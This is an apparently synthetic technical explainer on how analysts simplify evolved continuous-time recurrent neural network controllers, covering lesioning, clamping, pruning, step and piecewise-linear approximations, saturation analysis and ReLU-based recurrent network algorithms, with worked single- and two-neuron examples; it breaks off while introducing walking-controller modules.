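# Simplifying evolved neural networks in order to analyze them: idealization, lesioning, clamping, pruning and frozen inputs

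## Evolved controllers and why analysts simplify them

An evolved controller is a neural network that controls a robot or simulated agent, with parameters set by an evolutionary algorithm. Researchers in evolutionary robotics have been producing such networks since about 1990. Many of them work well, but because nobody designed them, nobody initially knows how they work. To find out, analysts usually simplify the network by replacing some parts with cruder ones, holding some constant, or removing some, until what remains is small enough to understand. Each of these steps changes the network, so an explanation may fit the simplified version better than the original.

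### How evolution sets the parameters

To evolve a controller, a program represents all the adjustable numbers of a network as a string, the genotype, and starts with a population of random strings. It builds a network from each string, lets that network drive the agent for a while, and scores the resulting behavior. The program makes more copies of strings with better scores for the next generation. It changes the copies slightly at random, and some algorithms also mix the strings of two parents. The cycle then repeats with the new generation.

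Gallagher and Beer's *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents* describes a typical case, a one-legged simulated agent evolved to catch falling objects. The agent walks along a horizontal line, with 15 proximity sensors fanned out above it. Its 22-neuron network has 15 sensory neurons, four interneurons, and three motor neurons that swing the leg and plant or lift the foot. Left-right symmetry and restricted wiring reduced the free parameters to 94, encoded at four bits each in a 376-bit genotype. The population held 100 genotypes, and all variation came from mutation. Each network was tested on six objects that started between 10 and 110 units to one side. Its error was the average of d², where d is the horizontal distance between agent and object when the object reaches the agent's level. After 143 generations, or about five days of computing, the best agent had an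 error of 1.40, a typical miss of little more than one unit in a world 500 units wide. On 2,000 objects dropped at random, its error was 9.19, a typical miss of about three units.

That formula does not include steps, sensors or neurons, so a modular network and a tangled one get the same score if they bring the agent to the same spot. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) counted this as an advantage of the method in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*. The evaluation function has to cover the task but need not assume anything about how to achieve it, so the evolved network may or may not be modular. Their simulated robots evolved to steer by two light sensors, although the evaluation function had no term for vision.

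Evolved controllers are hard to understand. In Gallagher and Beer's best walker, only five of the 15 proximity sensors responded to objects. An object that falls between the working sensors has no effect until it drops far enough to cross one of them, which is why the agent sometimes stops in the middle of its approach. Gallagher and Beer called the dynamics of evolved circuits "subtle and counter-intuitive". Cliff, Husbands and Harvey had already met the same difficulty in an early attempt to analyze such networks, *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (1992).

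Evolved networks sometimes have readable structure. *Emergent E-I Structure in Performance-Evolved Reservoir Networks of Neuronal Population Dynamics* (2026) describes recurrent networks that evolved purely to predict the activity of a standard model of two interacting neuron populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory. The evolved networks matched the model's pattern of excitation and inhibition for three of the four types of interaction, although they were not selected for this. Selection on performance doesn't guarantee such structure, so analysts have to inspect a network to find out whether it is there.

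### The equation of the network

Gallagher and Beer's controllers are continuous-time recurrent neural networks, or CTRNNs. In a CTRNN each neuron's state changes smoothly under a differential equation, and neurons may feed back on one another and on themselves. For neuron i the equation is

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ,  with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here yᵢ is the state of the neuron. *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator* (Olivares, Izquierdo and Beer, 2018) models the circuits a small worm uses to crawl, and interprets yᵢ as the cell's membrane voltage relative to its resting value. The left-hand side is the state's rate of change multiplied by the time constant τᵢ, so a neuron with a large τᵢ changes slowly. The term −yᵢ is a leak that pulls the state back to zero when nothing else acts on it.

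The function σ turns a state into an output between 0 and 1. The bias θⱼ shifts the point at which neuron j's output rises, so that the output is one half when yⱼ = −θⱼ. A neuron with a low bias stays off unless excited, and one with a high bias stays on unless inhibited. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The sum runs over all neurons, including i itself. The term Iᵢ is the input from outside the network, which in most controllers is a sensor reading multiplied by a strength that has also evolved.

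The equation is simple, but networks of this form can approximate any smooth flow if they have enough neurons. The survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) attributes the proof to Funahashi and Nakamura. An analyst who knows only that a controller is a CTRNN can therefore infer almost nothing about what it does.

### A single neuron with two resting states

One neuron is enough to show most of the concepts that analysts need. Take a neuron that excites itself with weight w = 6 and has bias θ = −3 and time constant τ = 1:

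dy/dt = −y + 6σ(y − 3) + I

A system's state space is the set of all states it can be in. For this neuron, it is a line of the possible values of y. For the 22-neuron walker, it has 22 dimensions, and the network's activity over time traces a path through it.

Suppose first that I = 0. The state stops changing wherever y = 6σ(y − 3), which happens at y = 0.424, y = 3 and y = 5.576. The middle point is unstable because the self-excitation there grows by 1.5 for every unit of y while the leak grows by only 1, so after any small push the state keeps moving away from 3. At the two outer points σ is nearly flat, so the leak grows faster than the self-excitation and the state returns after a small push. Each outer point is an attractor, a state towards which the system settles when its inputs are constant. (In networks of two or more neurons an attractor can also be a repeating cycle, such as the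 rhythm of a walking leg.) A system with two stable states under the same constant input is bistable. This neuron settles into the lower state if it starts below y = 3 and the upper state if it starts above, so it can store one bit of its own past.

The neuron is bistable only over a certain range of inputs. At rest, I = y − 6σ(y − 3). As y increases, the right-hand side rises, falls, then rises again, turning where the slope of 6σ equals 1. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the turning points lie where σ(1 − σ) = 1/6. That gives outputs of 0.211 and 0.789, and states of y = 1.683 and y = 4.317. The corresponding inputs are +0.415 and −0.415, respectively. Between those two inputs, the neuron has two stable states separated by an unstable one. Outside that range, it has a single resting state, which is stable.

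| Constant input I | Low stable state (output) | Unstable state | High stable state (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.28 (0.04) | none | none |
| 0 | 0.42 (0.07) | 3.00 | 5.58 (0.93) |
| +0.5 | none | none | 6.28 (0.96) |

A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's attractors as an input or parameter passes a critical value. This neuron has one at each end of its bistable range. As the input I rises through +0.415, the low stable state and the unstable state meet and vanish, so a neuron resting in the low state moves to the high one. It stays in the high state, at 5.576, when the input returns to zero, and drops back only if the input falls below −0.415.

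Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives a formula for these edges at any self-weight. Bias and input matter only through their sum, and for w = 6 the edges are at sums of −3.415 and −2.585. With θ = −3, this gives the range just derived. The paper also shows that a single neuron needs a self-weight above 4 to be bistable, because the slope of σ never exceeds one quarter.

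The neuron also takes time to cross the edge, which the resting states don't show. With I = +0.5 the low resting state no longer exists, but the neuron's state still moves slowly past where it used to be, at a rate that drops below 0.09 per unit of time. Integrating the equation from y = 0.424 shows that the neuron takes about 15 time units to get past y = 3. If the input returns to zero before then, the state falls back to where it started.

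These results can all be exact because there is only one neuron. With two, Beer counts six parameters even after fixing the time constants, and new bifurcations appear, including those that start or stop an oscillation. Some of the conditions for two neurons reduce, in general, to the roots of a sixth-degree polynomial, which Beer has to find numerically. Three neurons have twelve parameters. A network of 22 neurons, coupled to a leg and a stream of falling objects, is far too complex to analyze this way, so analysts simplify it.

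### What an analyst can change

Simplifying can mean altering the model, intervening on the running system, or restricting the conditions under which the system runs.

Altering the model means studying a different network in place of the original. Analysts may approximate, for example by replacing the smooth σ with a step function, or prune, permanently deleting connections or neurons while trying to preserve performance. The resulting network is small enough to work through by hand, but the explanation may not apply to the original. The size of an alteration does not reliably predict how much harm it does. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) found that removing selected couplings from some trained recurrent networks caused little loss, while changes of similar size elsewhere destroyed the behavior.

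An intervention keeps the original network but disturbs it while it runs. In a lesion, or ablation, the analyst removes the influence of a neuron or connection and measures the effect on behavior. Gallagher and Beer selectively eliminated neurons and traced the swing of their walker's leg mainly to two motor neurons and the leg-angle sensors. In the example neuron, lesioning the self-connection leaves dy/dt = −y + I, which has a single resting state at y = I, so the second stable state must depend on self-excitation. Pruning may delete the same connection, but its purpose is to produce a smaller network rather than to measure the effect of the deletion. Clamping, another intervention, holds a neuron, connection or input at a chosen constant value while the rest of the system runs.

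Restricting the conditions leaves the network intact but simplifies the conditions it runs under. For example, the analyst may freeze the sensory input at one value or switch off the random noise in a simulation. The table above treats the input I as constant. In a moving agent, I seldom stays constant for long because each step changes what the sensors pick up, so a neuron that needs 15 time units to switch may never have that long. A list of attractors shows where the state is heading under each input, but not whether it gets there before the input changes.

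### Three tests of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simplified network or account matches the original. Researchers can test it at three levels, and passing at each level is stronger evidence of fidelity than passing at the one before.

The performance test checks whether the simplified system still does the task. This is a sensible minimum, but evolution selected only for performance, and many mechanisms can deliver it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, quantified this in 30 recurrent networks, trained rather than evolved, that report whether a sequence of binary digits so far contains an odd or an even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activity of chosen groups of units with activity from a different sequence, to find the smallest group that reliably made the network give the other sequence's answer. That group had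 two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. They also constructed a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain whose outputs have identical statistics at the moment the answer appears. Setting the input and reading that output cannot tell the two apart, however many trials are run, but recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

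In the trajectory test, analysts check whether the internal states of the simplified network follow those of the original over time, at least for the neurons that both still have. A close match rules out many simplified networks that behave like the original but work differently. It can still mislead if the comparison covers only the situations used to build the simplification, because the match may then come from regularities in those situations rather than from a shared mechanism.

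The perturbation test deals with that weakness. The analyst disturbs the original in a way that wasn't used to build the simplified version, and checks whether the simplified version predicts the response. This rules out testing it with a lesion that helped to produce it. A switch that flips the instant its input passes ±0.415 can replace the example neuron in any task that depends only on whether the neuron is on or off after signals of strength ±0.5 lasting 50 time units. But the switch wrongly predicts that a pulse of +0.5 lasting 5 units will turn the original on.

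In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) show that a model can do well on the trajectory test and still fail the perturbation test. They used a simulated zebrafish larva, so they knew the true circuit and could check any model against it. An automated search found models that forecast the activity of 36 neural units better than the standard methods they tried when the fish saw one of three familiar patterns of visual motion. Those models failed on a fourth pattern, which the search had never used, and their internal connections did not match the true circuit. Models that started from knowledge of which connections exist also forecast activity well under the fourth pattern, and they closely recovered the signs and strengths of the connections.

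Evolved controllers show the same thing on a small scale. Gallagher and Beer also evolved agents that had to catch an object from memory because they could not see once they began to move. One agent had a lower error than another on the six trials used for selection (164.86 against 222.53) but a higher error on 2,000 random trials (237.58 against 138.59). It had apparently memorized a set of positions and could not move to places between them, which the six selection trials did not reveal. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) also uses unfamiliar conditions, testing how trained networks extrapolate to find differences that their performance on the task does not show.

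A new condition can be a simple physical change. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), which deals with the many ways a body can produce one movement, suggests adding a load, changing the limb's inertia or cutting a sensory nerve, and then replaying motor commands that worked before the change.

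## Replacing smooth neurons with switches or linear segments

The curve σ is the only nonlinear part of the CTRNN equation. Replacing it with a function made of straight lines splits the equation into linear problems, which have standard solutions. Let x be a neuron's state plus its bias. The crudest replacement is a step function, which outputs 0 when x is below zero and 1 when x is above zero. A less crude replacement has three linear pieces, with an output of 0 for x below −2, 1/2 + x/4 between −2 and 2, and 1 above 2. At x = 0, the middle piece has the same height and slope as σ.

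### What each replacement makes solvable

With steps, every neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron crosses its threshold, the input to each one stays constant, and neuron i moves towards a target Tᵢ, which is the sum of the weights from all the neurons that are on, plus the outside input Iᵢ. Its path is an exponential approach:

yᵢ(t) = Tᵢ + (yᵢ(0) − Tᵢ) e^(−t/τᵢ)

To follow the whole network, the analyst calculates when each neuron would reach its threshold at yᵢ = −θᵢ, flips the neuron that would get there first, and recalculates the targets. An on/off pattern is a stable state if every neuron is already on the same side of its threshold as its target.

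Biologists use networks of this kind, called switching networks, as models in their own right. Beer and Daniels (2010), in *Saturation Probabilities of Continuous-Time Sigmoidal Networks*, credit these models with important insights but point out that they turn graded interactions into thresholds. Boolean networks, which update on/off values by logical rules, also lose the details of timing.

With three linear pieces, each neuron is off, on, or somewhere on the middle slope. Each combination of these conditions defines a region of the state space in which the network obeys one linear equation. The analyst solves that equation for its equilibrium, the point where nothing changes, and checks whether the point lies inside the region. If it lies outside, the equilibrium is "virtual" and the network does not have it. The stability of a real equilibrium depends on the equation's eigenvalues, whose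 real parts are the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. If all the real parts are negative, disturbances die out. Neurons that are fully off or on do not pass small disturbances to others, so only neurons on the middle slope affect one another's stability.

The number of cases to analyze grows exponentially with the size of the network. A network of N neurons has 2ᴺ on/off patterns under the step and 3ᴺ regions under the linear pieces. Two neurons give 4 patterns or 9 regions, six give 64 or 729, and the 22 neurons of Gallagher and Beer's walker give about 4.2 million or 31 billion. Haschke and Steil (2004) found a similar problem in smooth networks that update in discrete time steps. They derived exact expressions for the bifurcations, but the complexity of the resulting diagrams grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

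The example neuron excites itself with weight 6 and has a bias of −3. If it is resting in its low state and receives a steady input of +4, the original and both simplified versions switch on, but the step version takes twice as long as the original. The step version starts at y = 0, moves towards 4, and crosses its threshold at y = 3 after ln 4 = 1.39 time units. The three-piece version also moves towards 4 at first, but reaches the middle slope at y = 1 after ln(4/3) = 0.29 units. Its self-excitation then starts to grow, the equation becomes dy/dt = 0.5y + 2.5, and y passes 3 after another 0.58 units, or 0.86 in all. The original takes 0.69 units to reach the same point when its equation is integrated numerically.

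### The bistable range of one neuron under each version

Timing errors matter less if the analyst only wants to know which states the neuron can rest in. The analyst can check those states in the same neuron by comparing the range of constant inputs over which each version is bistable.

With the step function, the neuron can rest in the off state, at y = I, if I is below its threshold of 3. It can rest in the on state, at y = 6 + I, if I > −3. Both states therefore exist for inputs between −3 and 3, a range of width 6. For any positive self-weight w, the width is w, because switching on adds exactly w to the neuron's input.

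With the linear pieces, the off state requires y − 3 to be below −2, so I must be less than 1. The on state requires 6 + I − 3 to be above 2, so I must be more than −1. Both states therefore exist when I is between −1 and 1, a range of width 2, or w − 4 in general. A third equilibrium lies between them on the middle slope, at y = 3 − 2I. It is unstable because any deviation from it grows at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time.

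The original neuron has a closed formula for the two edges, which Beer and Daniels give in terms of the sum of input and bias:

±2 ln[(√w + √(w − 4))/2] − [w ± √(w(w − 4))]/2

The upper signs give the left edge and the lower signs the right. Subtracting one from the other gives the width:

√(w(w − 4)) − 4 ln[(√w + √(w − 4))/2]

For w = 6 this is 3.46 − 2.63 = 0.83. The table shows the results of the three calculations for other self-weights, with the bias always set to −w/2 to center the range on zero input.

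| Self-weight (bias) | Width under the step | Width under the linear pieces | Width in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (−1.5) | 3 | not bistable | not bistable |
| 6 (−3) | 6 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 20 (−10) | 20 | 16 | 12.1 |
| 100 (−50) | 100 | 96 | 88.8 |

The first row shows the most serious failure. With a self-weight of 3, the original neuron has a single resting state at every input, so it cannot store anything. The step neuron has two resting states for any input between −1.5 and 1.5. An analyst who used the step would conclude that the neuron could remember a past signal, when that memory came entirely from the substitution. The linear pieces avoid this mistake because their steepest slope is the same as that of σ, so they need the same self-weight of 4 to become bistable. At that weight, the two edges of the bistable range meet at a single point, which Beer places at a bias of −2 when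 there is no outside input.

The linear pieces still exaggerate the range. At an input of +0.5, the original neuron with w = 6 eventually leaves its low state, but both simplified versions stay there forever, so they have a stable state that the original lacks.

As the weight w grows, the step's error shrinks relative to the true width but grows in absolute terms. The step overstates the width by 620% at w = 6, 65% at w = 20 and 13% at w = 100, while the absolute error rises from 5.2 to 7.9 to 11.2. For large w the true width is close to w − 2 − 2 ln w, so the absolute error keeps growing, though very slowly. The step is therefore a good guide to whether a strongly self-exciting neuron holds its state under weak inputs, but a poor guide to the exact input at which the neuron switches.

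Giving the step neuron a new self-weight of 0.83 and a new bias of −0.415 can also make the edges match, but the timing is still wrong. If an input of +0.5 arrives when this neuron is at y = 0, it switches after about 1.8 time units, while the original takes about 15.

### A two-neuron oscillator

The step can also remove behavior that the original has. Take two neurons that each excite themselves with weight 4.5. Neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with weight 1, and neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1 with weight −1. Both time constants are 1, the biases are −1.75 and −2.75, and there is no outside input. If x₁ and x₂ are the states plus biases, and o₁ and o₂ the outputs, the equations are:

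dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4.5(o₁ − ½) − (o₂ − ½)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 4.5(o₂ − ½) + (o₁ − ½)

The original network's only equilibrium is at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the eigenvalues are 0.125 ± 0.25i. Small disturbances grow because the real part is positive, and they rotate because the imaginary part is nonzero. The states remain bounded because the outputs stay between 0 and 1. In two dimensions, a bounded path that cannot settle at an equilibrium must approach a repeating cycle, so this network oscillates.

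Replacing σ with a step turns the oscillator into a memory with four stable states. If both neurons are on, the target for x₁ is 2.25 − 0.5 = 1.75 and the target for x₂ is 2.25 + 0.5 = 2.75. Both targets are above zero, so both neurons stay on. The other three patterns are also stable, because each neuron's influence on itself (2.25) is stronger than the other neuron's influence on it (0.5).

The network still oscillates with linear segments. Each of the nine regions has to be checked for an equilibrium. In the central region, where both neurons are on the middle slope, the equilibrium and its eigenvalues are the same as in the original. In the region where both neurons are fully on, the solution is again x₁ = 1.75 and x₂ = 2.75, but x₁ would have to be at least 2 for neuron 1 to be fully on, so this equilibrium is virtual. In the region where neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is on its middle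 slope, the solution has x₂ = −4, which is well outside the region. The solutions for the other outer regions are ruled out in the same two ways, so the only equilibrium is the unstable one in the central region.

If all the weights and biases are doubled, the step approximation gives the right answer. Each smooth neuron then has a self-weight of 9 and stays bistable for inputs within 1.43 of the middle of its range. The other neuron can shift its input by at most 1, so the smooth network has the same four stable states as the step network and no longer oscillates. The step network has four stable states with either set of weights and biases, so the step analysis alone can't distinguish the two cases.

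### Symmetric weights

In 1984 the physicist John Hopfield compared a network of smooth neurons, with essentially the same equation as a CTRNN, to his earlier model in which each neuron is either on or off. He identified conditions under which the two models have matching stable states. The main condition is that the weights are symmetric, meaning that the connection from neuron i to neuron j has the same strength as the one from j to i.

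With symmetric weights, it is possible to write down a quantity, usually called the energy, that the network can only decrease. In CTRNN notation it is

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼoᵢoⱼ − Σᵢ Iᵢoᵢ + Σᵢ ∫ (σ⁻¹(s) − θᵢ) ds

where each integral runs up to the neuron's current output oᵢ, and σ⁻¹ is the inverse of σ. Differentiating gives dE/dt = −Σᵢ τᵢ σ′(yᵢ + θᵢ)(dyᵢ/dt)², where σ′ is the slope of σ. Every term in that sum is positive or zero, so E falls whenever any state is changing. A repeating cycle would have to bring E back to an earlier value, which is impossible, so the network always comes to rest.

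Only the integral in the formula depends on the neuron's shape, σ. As σ becomes steeper, σ⁻¹ shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches the energy of the two-state network. Hopfield showed that in this limit, and with no self-connections, the stable states of the two networks correspond. As σ becomes gentler, the smooth network's stable states move away from fully on and fully off, and eventually some merge and disappear. Making σ steeper by some factor has the same effect as multiplying all the weights, biases and inputs by that factor, which is why replacing σ with a step worked better in the examples with larger weights.

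Evolved controllers rarely meet Hopfield's main condition, that the weights be symmetric. Evolution usually sets the weight in each direction separately, and a controller that produces a walking rhythm by itself needs a cycle, which symmetric weights rule out. The oscillator above breaks the condition with its weights of 1 and −1. The left-right symmetry that Gallagher and Beer imposed on their walker is of a different kind, since it makes one side of the network a mirror image of the other but does not make the two connections between any pair of neurons equal. So for most evolved controllers, the analyst has no general guarantee that a step version has the right stable states, and has to check it against the original.

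### Exact boundaries and saturated neurons

In his work on CTRNNs, Beer keeps σ and looks for what can be calculated with it. In a 1995 study of small networks, he used elementary analysis and numerical work to describe the behavior and bifurcations of one- and two-neuron circuits fairly completely, with exact formulas in many cases. He also obtained some results for larger networks and showed that small circuits can produce chaos, meaning irregular activity that never repeats and in which tiny differences grow.

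His 2006 study extended the exact part to networks of any size. As Beer and Daniels describe it, he derived exact expressions for two sets of boundaries in parameter space. One set marks saddle-node bifurcations, the kind found at the edges of the example neuron's bistable range. The other marks Hopf bifurcations, where an equilibrium changes stability and a small oscillation appears or disappears. Exact expressions are possible because, given the weights and a chosen set of outputs, one can easily calculate the biases that would make those outputs an equilibrium. Finding the equilibria for given biases generally requires numerical search. The expressions cover only these local bifurcations, which show up in the behavior close to an equilibrium, and not events such as a collision between a large cycle and a distant equilibrium.

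Beer plotted the boundaries for small networks and found that the outermost saddle-node boundaries divide the parameter space according to how many neurons are active. Beyond these boundaries, a neuron is saturated, meaning its output stays near 0 or 1 whatever the rest of the network does. If all but M of a network's neurons are saturated, it behaves in the long run like a network of M neurons. Beer and Daniels call M the effective dimensionality. If a ten-neuron controller has an effective dimensionality of two, an analyst can therefore replace the eight saturated neurons with constants.

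To classify a neuron, the analyst compares its bias with two limits. The lower limit is the left edge of its bistable range minus the largest input the other neurons could send it. The upper limit is the right edge minus the smallest such input. The neuron is always off if its bias is below the lower limit, always on if its bias is above the upper limit, and active if its bias is in between.

Suppose the example neuron also receives a connection of weight 2 from another neuron. If the other neuron is active, it contributes between 0 and 2. The left edge is at −3.415 and the right edge at −2.585, so the limits are −5.415 and −2.585. The bias of −3 lies between them, so the example neuron is active. If the other neuron is always on, it contributes exactly 2 and the limits become −5.415 and −4.585. The bias of −3 is now above both, so the example neuron is always on too. One saturated neuron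 can therefore saturate the next, which further reduces the effective dimensionality.

The second calculation is approximate because it assumed that a neuron that is always on contributes the full weight of 2. *Estimating Saturation Volumes in CTRNNs* (Daniels, 2006) makes this assumption explicit by counting a saturated neuron's output as exactly 0 or exactly 1. The real output only comes close to these values. At the right edge of its bistable range, the example neuron's high state has an output of 0.96. If that neuron fed another through a weight of 10, the approximation would overstate the input by 0.4, nearly enough to move a second copy of the example neuron from the middle of its bistable range to the edge. Beer's regions therefore become exact only asymptotically, as the saturated neurons move further into saturation, and they are least reliable close to their own boundaries.

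Neurons with self-weights below 4 need a further approximation because they have no bistable range, and so no sharp edge between active and saturated. Beer and Daniels place the limits where the three linear pieces meet, and acknowledge that the exact choice is "somewhat arbitrary". To speed up the calculation, Daniels also uses straight-line limits for self-weights above 4. This replaces the exact width of the bistable range with w − 4, the width under the linear pieces, and he notes that the estimate gets worse where the two widths differ substantially.

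The aim of both papers is to calculate how likely a randomly chosen network is to have a given effective dimensionality. The geometry of the regions makes this calculation demanding. With Beer's earlier method, finding the probability that all four neurons of a random four-neuron network are saturated required more than 250 million four-dimensional integrals. Beer and Daniels reduced the task to one-dimensional integrals. Their classification covers every state the network itself could reach with outside inputs held constant, so it can miss a neuron that is saturated during only part of a behavior. Analysts of walking controllers handle such neurons by dividing the behavior into phases, each with its own "dynamical module" of active neurons.

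### Networks built from linear pieces

If researchers build a network from linear pieces in the first place, they don't need to approximate it afterwards. A group around Daniel Durstewitz in Mannheim and Heidelberg works with such piecewise-linear recurrent networks. Their basic unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. In the basic version, the network moves from one time step to the next by the rule

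z(t) = A z(t−1) + W max(z(t−1), 0) + h

where z is the list of unit states, A holds each unit's direct influence on its own next state, W holds the connections between units, and h is a constant. Each unit is either above or below zero, so a network of M units has 2ᴹ regions, with a linear rule in each.

The three-piece neuron fits into this framework because its output, ¼[max(x + 2, 0) − max(x − 2, 0)], can be built from two ReLUs. Researchers could therefore evolve a controller with three-piece neurons from the start and analyze it exactly, at least under constant input. The networks in the following studies, however, are trained rather than evolved, and most are fitted to recordings of some other system.

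Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues introduced an algorithm that finds equilibria and repeating cycles in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023). An exhaustive search is again impractical because finding a cycle of k steps in a network of M units would mean considering about 2ᴹᵏ combinations of regions, or about 10¹⁵ for ten units and five steps. The algorithm instead starts with a random guess about which units are above zero at each step. Under that guess the rule is linear, so the algorithm can solve for the cycle directly. If the signs of the solution match the guess, the cycle is real. If not, the algorithm uses those signs as its next guess, and after enough failures it starts again from a new random guess.

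The algorithm is much more efficient than the number of possible combinations would suggest. In tests on two-unit networks, the number of combinations it tried before finding a cycle grew roughly linearly with the cycle's length. In larger networks built to contain one known equilibrium, the growth with network size depended on the eigenvalues, but was polynomial or slower in the cases that Eisenmann and colleagues considered reasonable.

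Their proof that the search takes at most linear time applies only when the matrix norms of A and W add up to less than 1. Under this condition, any two states move closer together at every step, so the network has exactly one equilibrium and no cycles. For networks with several attractors, which an analyst would most want to search, the evidence for speed is numerical. Every cycle that the algorithm reports is exact, but a search that stops after finitely many attempts may have missed some.

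The largest example is a network with six state variables, 20 hidden ReLUs and 272 parameters, trained to reproduce the membrane voltage of a rodent cortical neuron. The algorithm found a stable cycle of 39 steps that corresponds to the cell's repeated spiking. The 20 flat boundaries set by the ReLUs can divide the six-dimensional state space into at most 60,460 regions, which is far too many to examine by hand. Eisenmann and colleagues give a higher count of 2²⁰, or about a million, because they count one region for each on/off pattern of the hidden units, including many patterns that cannot occur.

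An analyst who knows the attractors still has to find out which starting states lead to each one. In the example neuron, the unstable state at y = 3 separates the two outcomes. In a network with many units, the boundary between outcomes is a surface associated with a saddle, an equilibrium or cycle that attracts in some directions and repels in others. This surface is the saddle's stable manifold, which consists of the states that flow into the saddle. The states that flow out of the saddle form its unstable manifold.

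Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, trace both. Their algorithm first finds the saddle with the 2023 method. Close to the saddle, the eigenvectors of the local linear rule give the manifold exactly. The algorithm places sample points on this piece, follows them backwards in time (or forwards, for the unstable manifold) until they enter a new region, and uses them to position the next piece. It repeats this from region to region. Following points backwards only works if each state has a single predecessor, so the researchers add a training penalty that encourages this. Applying the penalty to 1% of the regions was enough to ensure single predecessors almost everywhere.

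They tested the method on four systems:

- The Duffing oscillator is a standard two-dimensional system that can come to rest in either of two states. The boundary computed for a trained network with two states and ten hidden units agreed with the paths of the true system.
- For a task with two choices, they trained a network of 15 units, six of them ReLUs. It had one stable state for each choice, and the boundary between them consisted of several flat pieces.
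- The Lorenz system is a three-variable model of convection and a standard example of chaos. The network saw only paths on the chaotic attractor, but the manifolds of its saddle agreed well with those calculated from the original equations.
- A network of 25 units, six of them ReLUs, learned the voltage of a cortical neuron. It had a spiking cycle of 38 steps and a stable resting state, separated by a curved 24-dimensional surface.

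This algorithm's results are less exact than those of the 2023 algorithm because it fits a surface to its sample points statistically where the eigenvectors are not enough. In chaotic systems, the manifolds can fold into infinitely fine structures, which no finite set of pieces can reproduce. The worst-case running time still doubles with each additional ReLU, although trained networks tend to enter only a small fraction of their regions.

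Both algorithms apply to networks that update in discrete time steps, whereas a CTRNN changes continuously. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, February 2026) presents a version governed by a differential equation. Within each region, the path is a sum of exponentials. The program calculates when the path will first reach a boundary, moves directly to that moment, and continues with the exponentials of the next region. The procedure is the same as for the step network, except that finding the crossing time requires a numerical search because several exponentials add up.

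Equilibria are again found by solving a linear equation in each region. To find a cycle, the analyst guesses the sequence of regions it passes through, and a solver adjusts the starting point and the time spent in each region until the path closes. This took less than 15 seconds for networks with fewer than 40 units and 30 ReLUs.

The main practical gain is faster training. On the Lorenz system, a continuous-time network with ten ReLUs trained in 33 seconds, while a neural ODE, a standard continuous-time alternative, took 107 seconds with the best of the three numerical solvers tested. The discrete-time network trained in under 5 seconds, but it needs data at regular intervals. Brändle and colleagues also used a simple simulated neuron whose voltage resets abruptly after each spike, and gave the networks only a random 10% of the observations. The average short-term error was 0.064 for the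 continuous-time network and 0.17 for the discrete-time one. The continuous-time network also made better forecasts of irregularly sampled heartbeats from ten people.

### From the network to the data

These algorithms find attractors of the trained network. Whether the recorded system has the same attractors depends on how well the network fits it, so when the network is built from linear pieces, distortion can arise in fitting it rather than in analyzing it.

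Brändle and colleagues measure the fit in two ways. One compares where the network and the real system spend their time in state space, and ranges from 0 (a perfect match) with no upper limit. The other compares the strengths of the rhythms they produce, and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. The table gives the median results.

| System | Continuous-time network: states / rhythms | Discrete-time network: states / rhythms |
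|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 0.37 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.08 |
| Simulated neuron, regular data | 3.5 / 0.23 | 3.3 / 0.23 |
| Simulated neuron, 10% of data | 6.6 / 0.23 | 15.3 / 0.50 |
| Recorded cortical neuron | 4.0 / 0.47 | 3.9 / 0.47 |

The fit is closest for the Lorenz system, whose true equations are available for checking. The trained networks also had equilibria close to the true ones, although the training data came only from the chaotic attractor. For the recorded neuron, the mismatch in rhythms is about four times as large for the continuous-time network, and the true equations are unknown. This network is bistable, with both a spiking cycle and a stable resting state. Brändle and colleagues note that bistability is common in cortical neurons, which makes the result plausible but does not show that this cell is bistable.

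Small changes in a network's parameters can also change its attractors abruptly. In the 2023 study, the network fitted to a cortical neuron was already producing realistic spikes when a further training step took it across a bifurcation, and its states diverged towards minus infinity. A network can therefore match a recording well even when a small change in its parameters would make it behave quite differently. A direct test of the bistable model would be to inject a brief current that the model predicts will switch the cell from spiking to rest, and see whether the cell stops spiking and stays at rest.

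## Treating part of the network as constant in walking controllers

In a network that produces a walking rhythm, many neurons spend most of the cycle almost fully on or almost fully off. An analyst can treat such a neuron as a constant except while it switches, which leaves fewer variables to follow at any one time. Unlike the step approximation, this method keeps the smooth function σ.

Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999), in *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, applied this idea to evolved central pattern generators (CPGs), circuits that produce a rhythm without needing rhythmic input. Their unit of analysis is the dynamical module, a set of neurons that switch together from one quasistable state to another while the inputs they receive from the other neurons stay nearly constant. A quasistable state is one that the network stays close to for a while before leaving. In a companion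 paper, they developed the concept on a single evolved circuit and used it to work out constraints on the circuit's architecture, explain the durations of its phases, and predict the effects of changing its parameters.

### Finding the modules

A two-neuron circuit is enough to show the method. This one is the oscillator from the previous section with both self-weights raised to 6. Neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with weight 2, and neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1 with weight −2. The biases are −2 and −4, and both time constants are 1.

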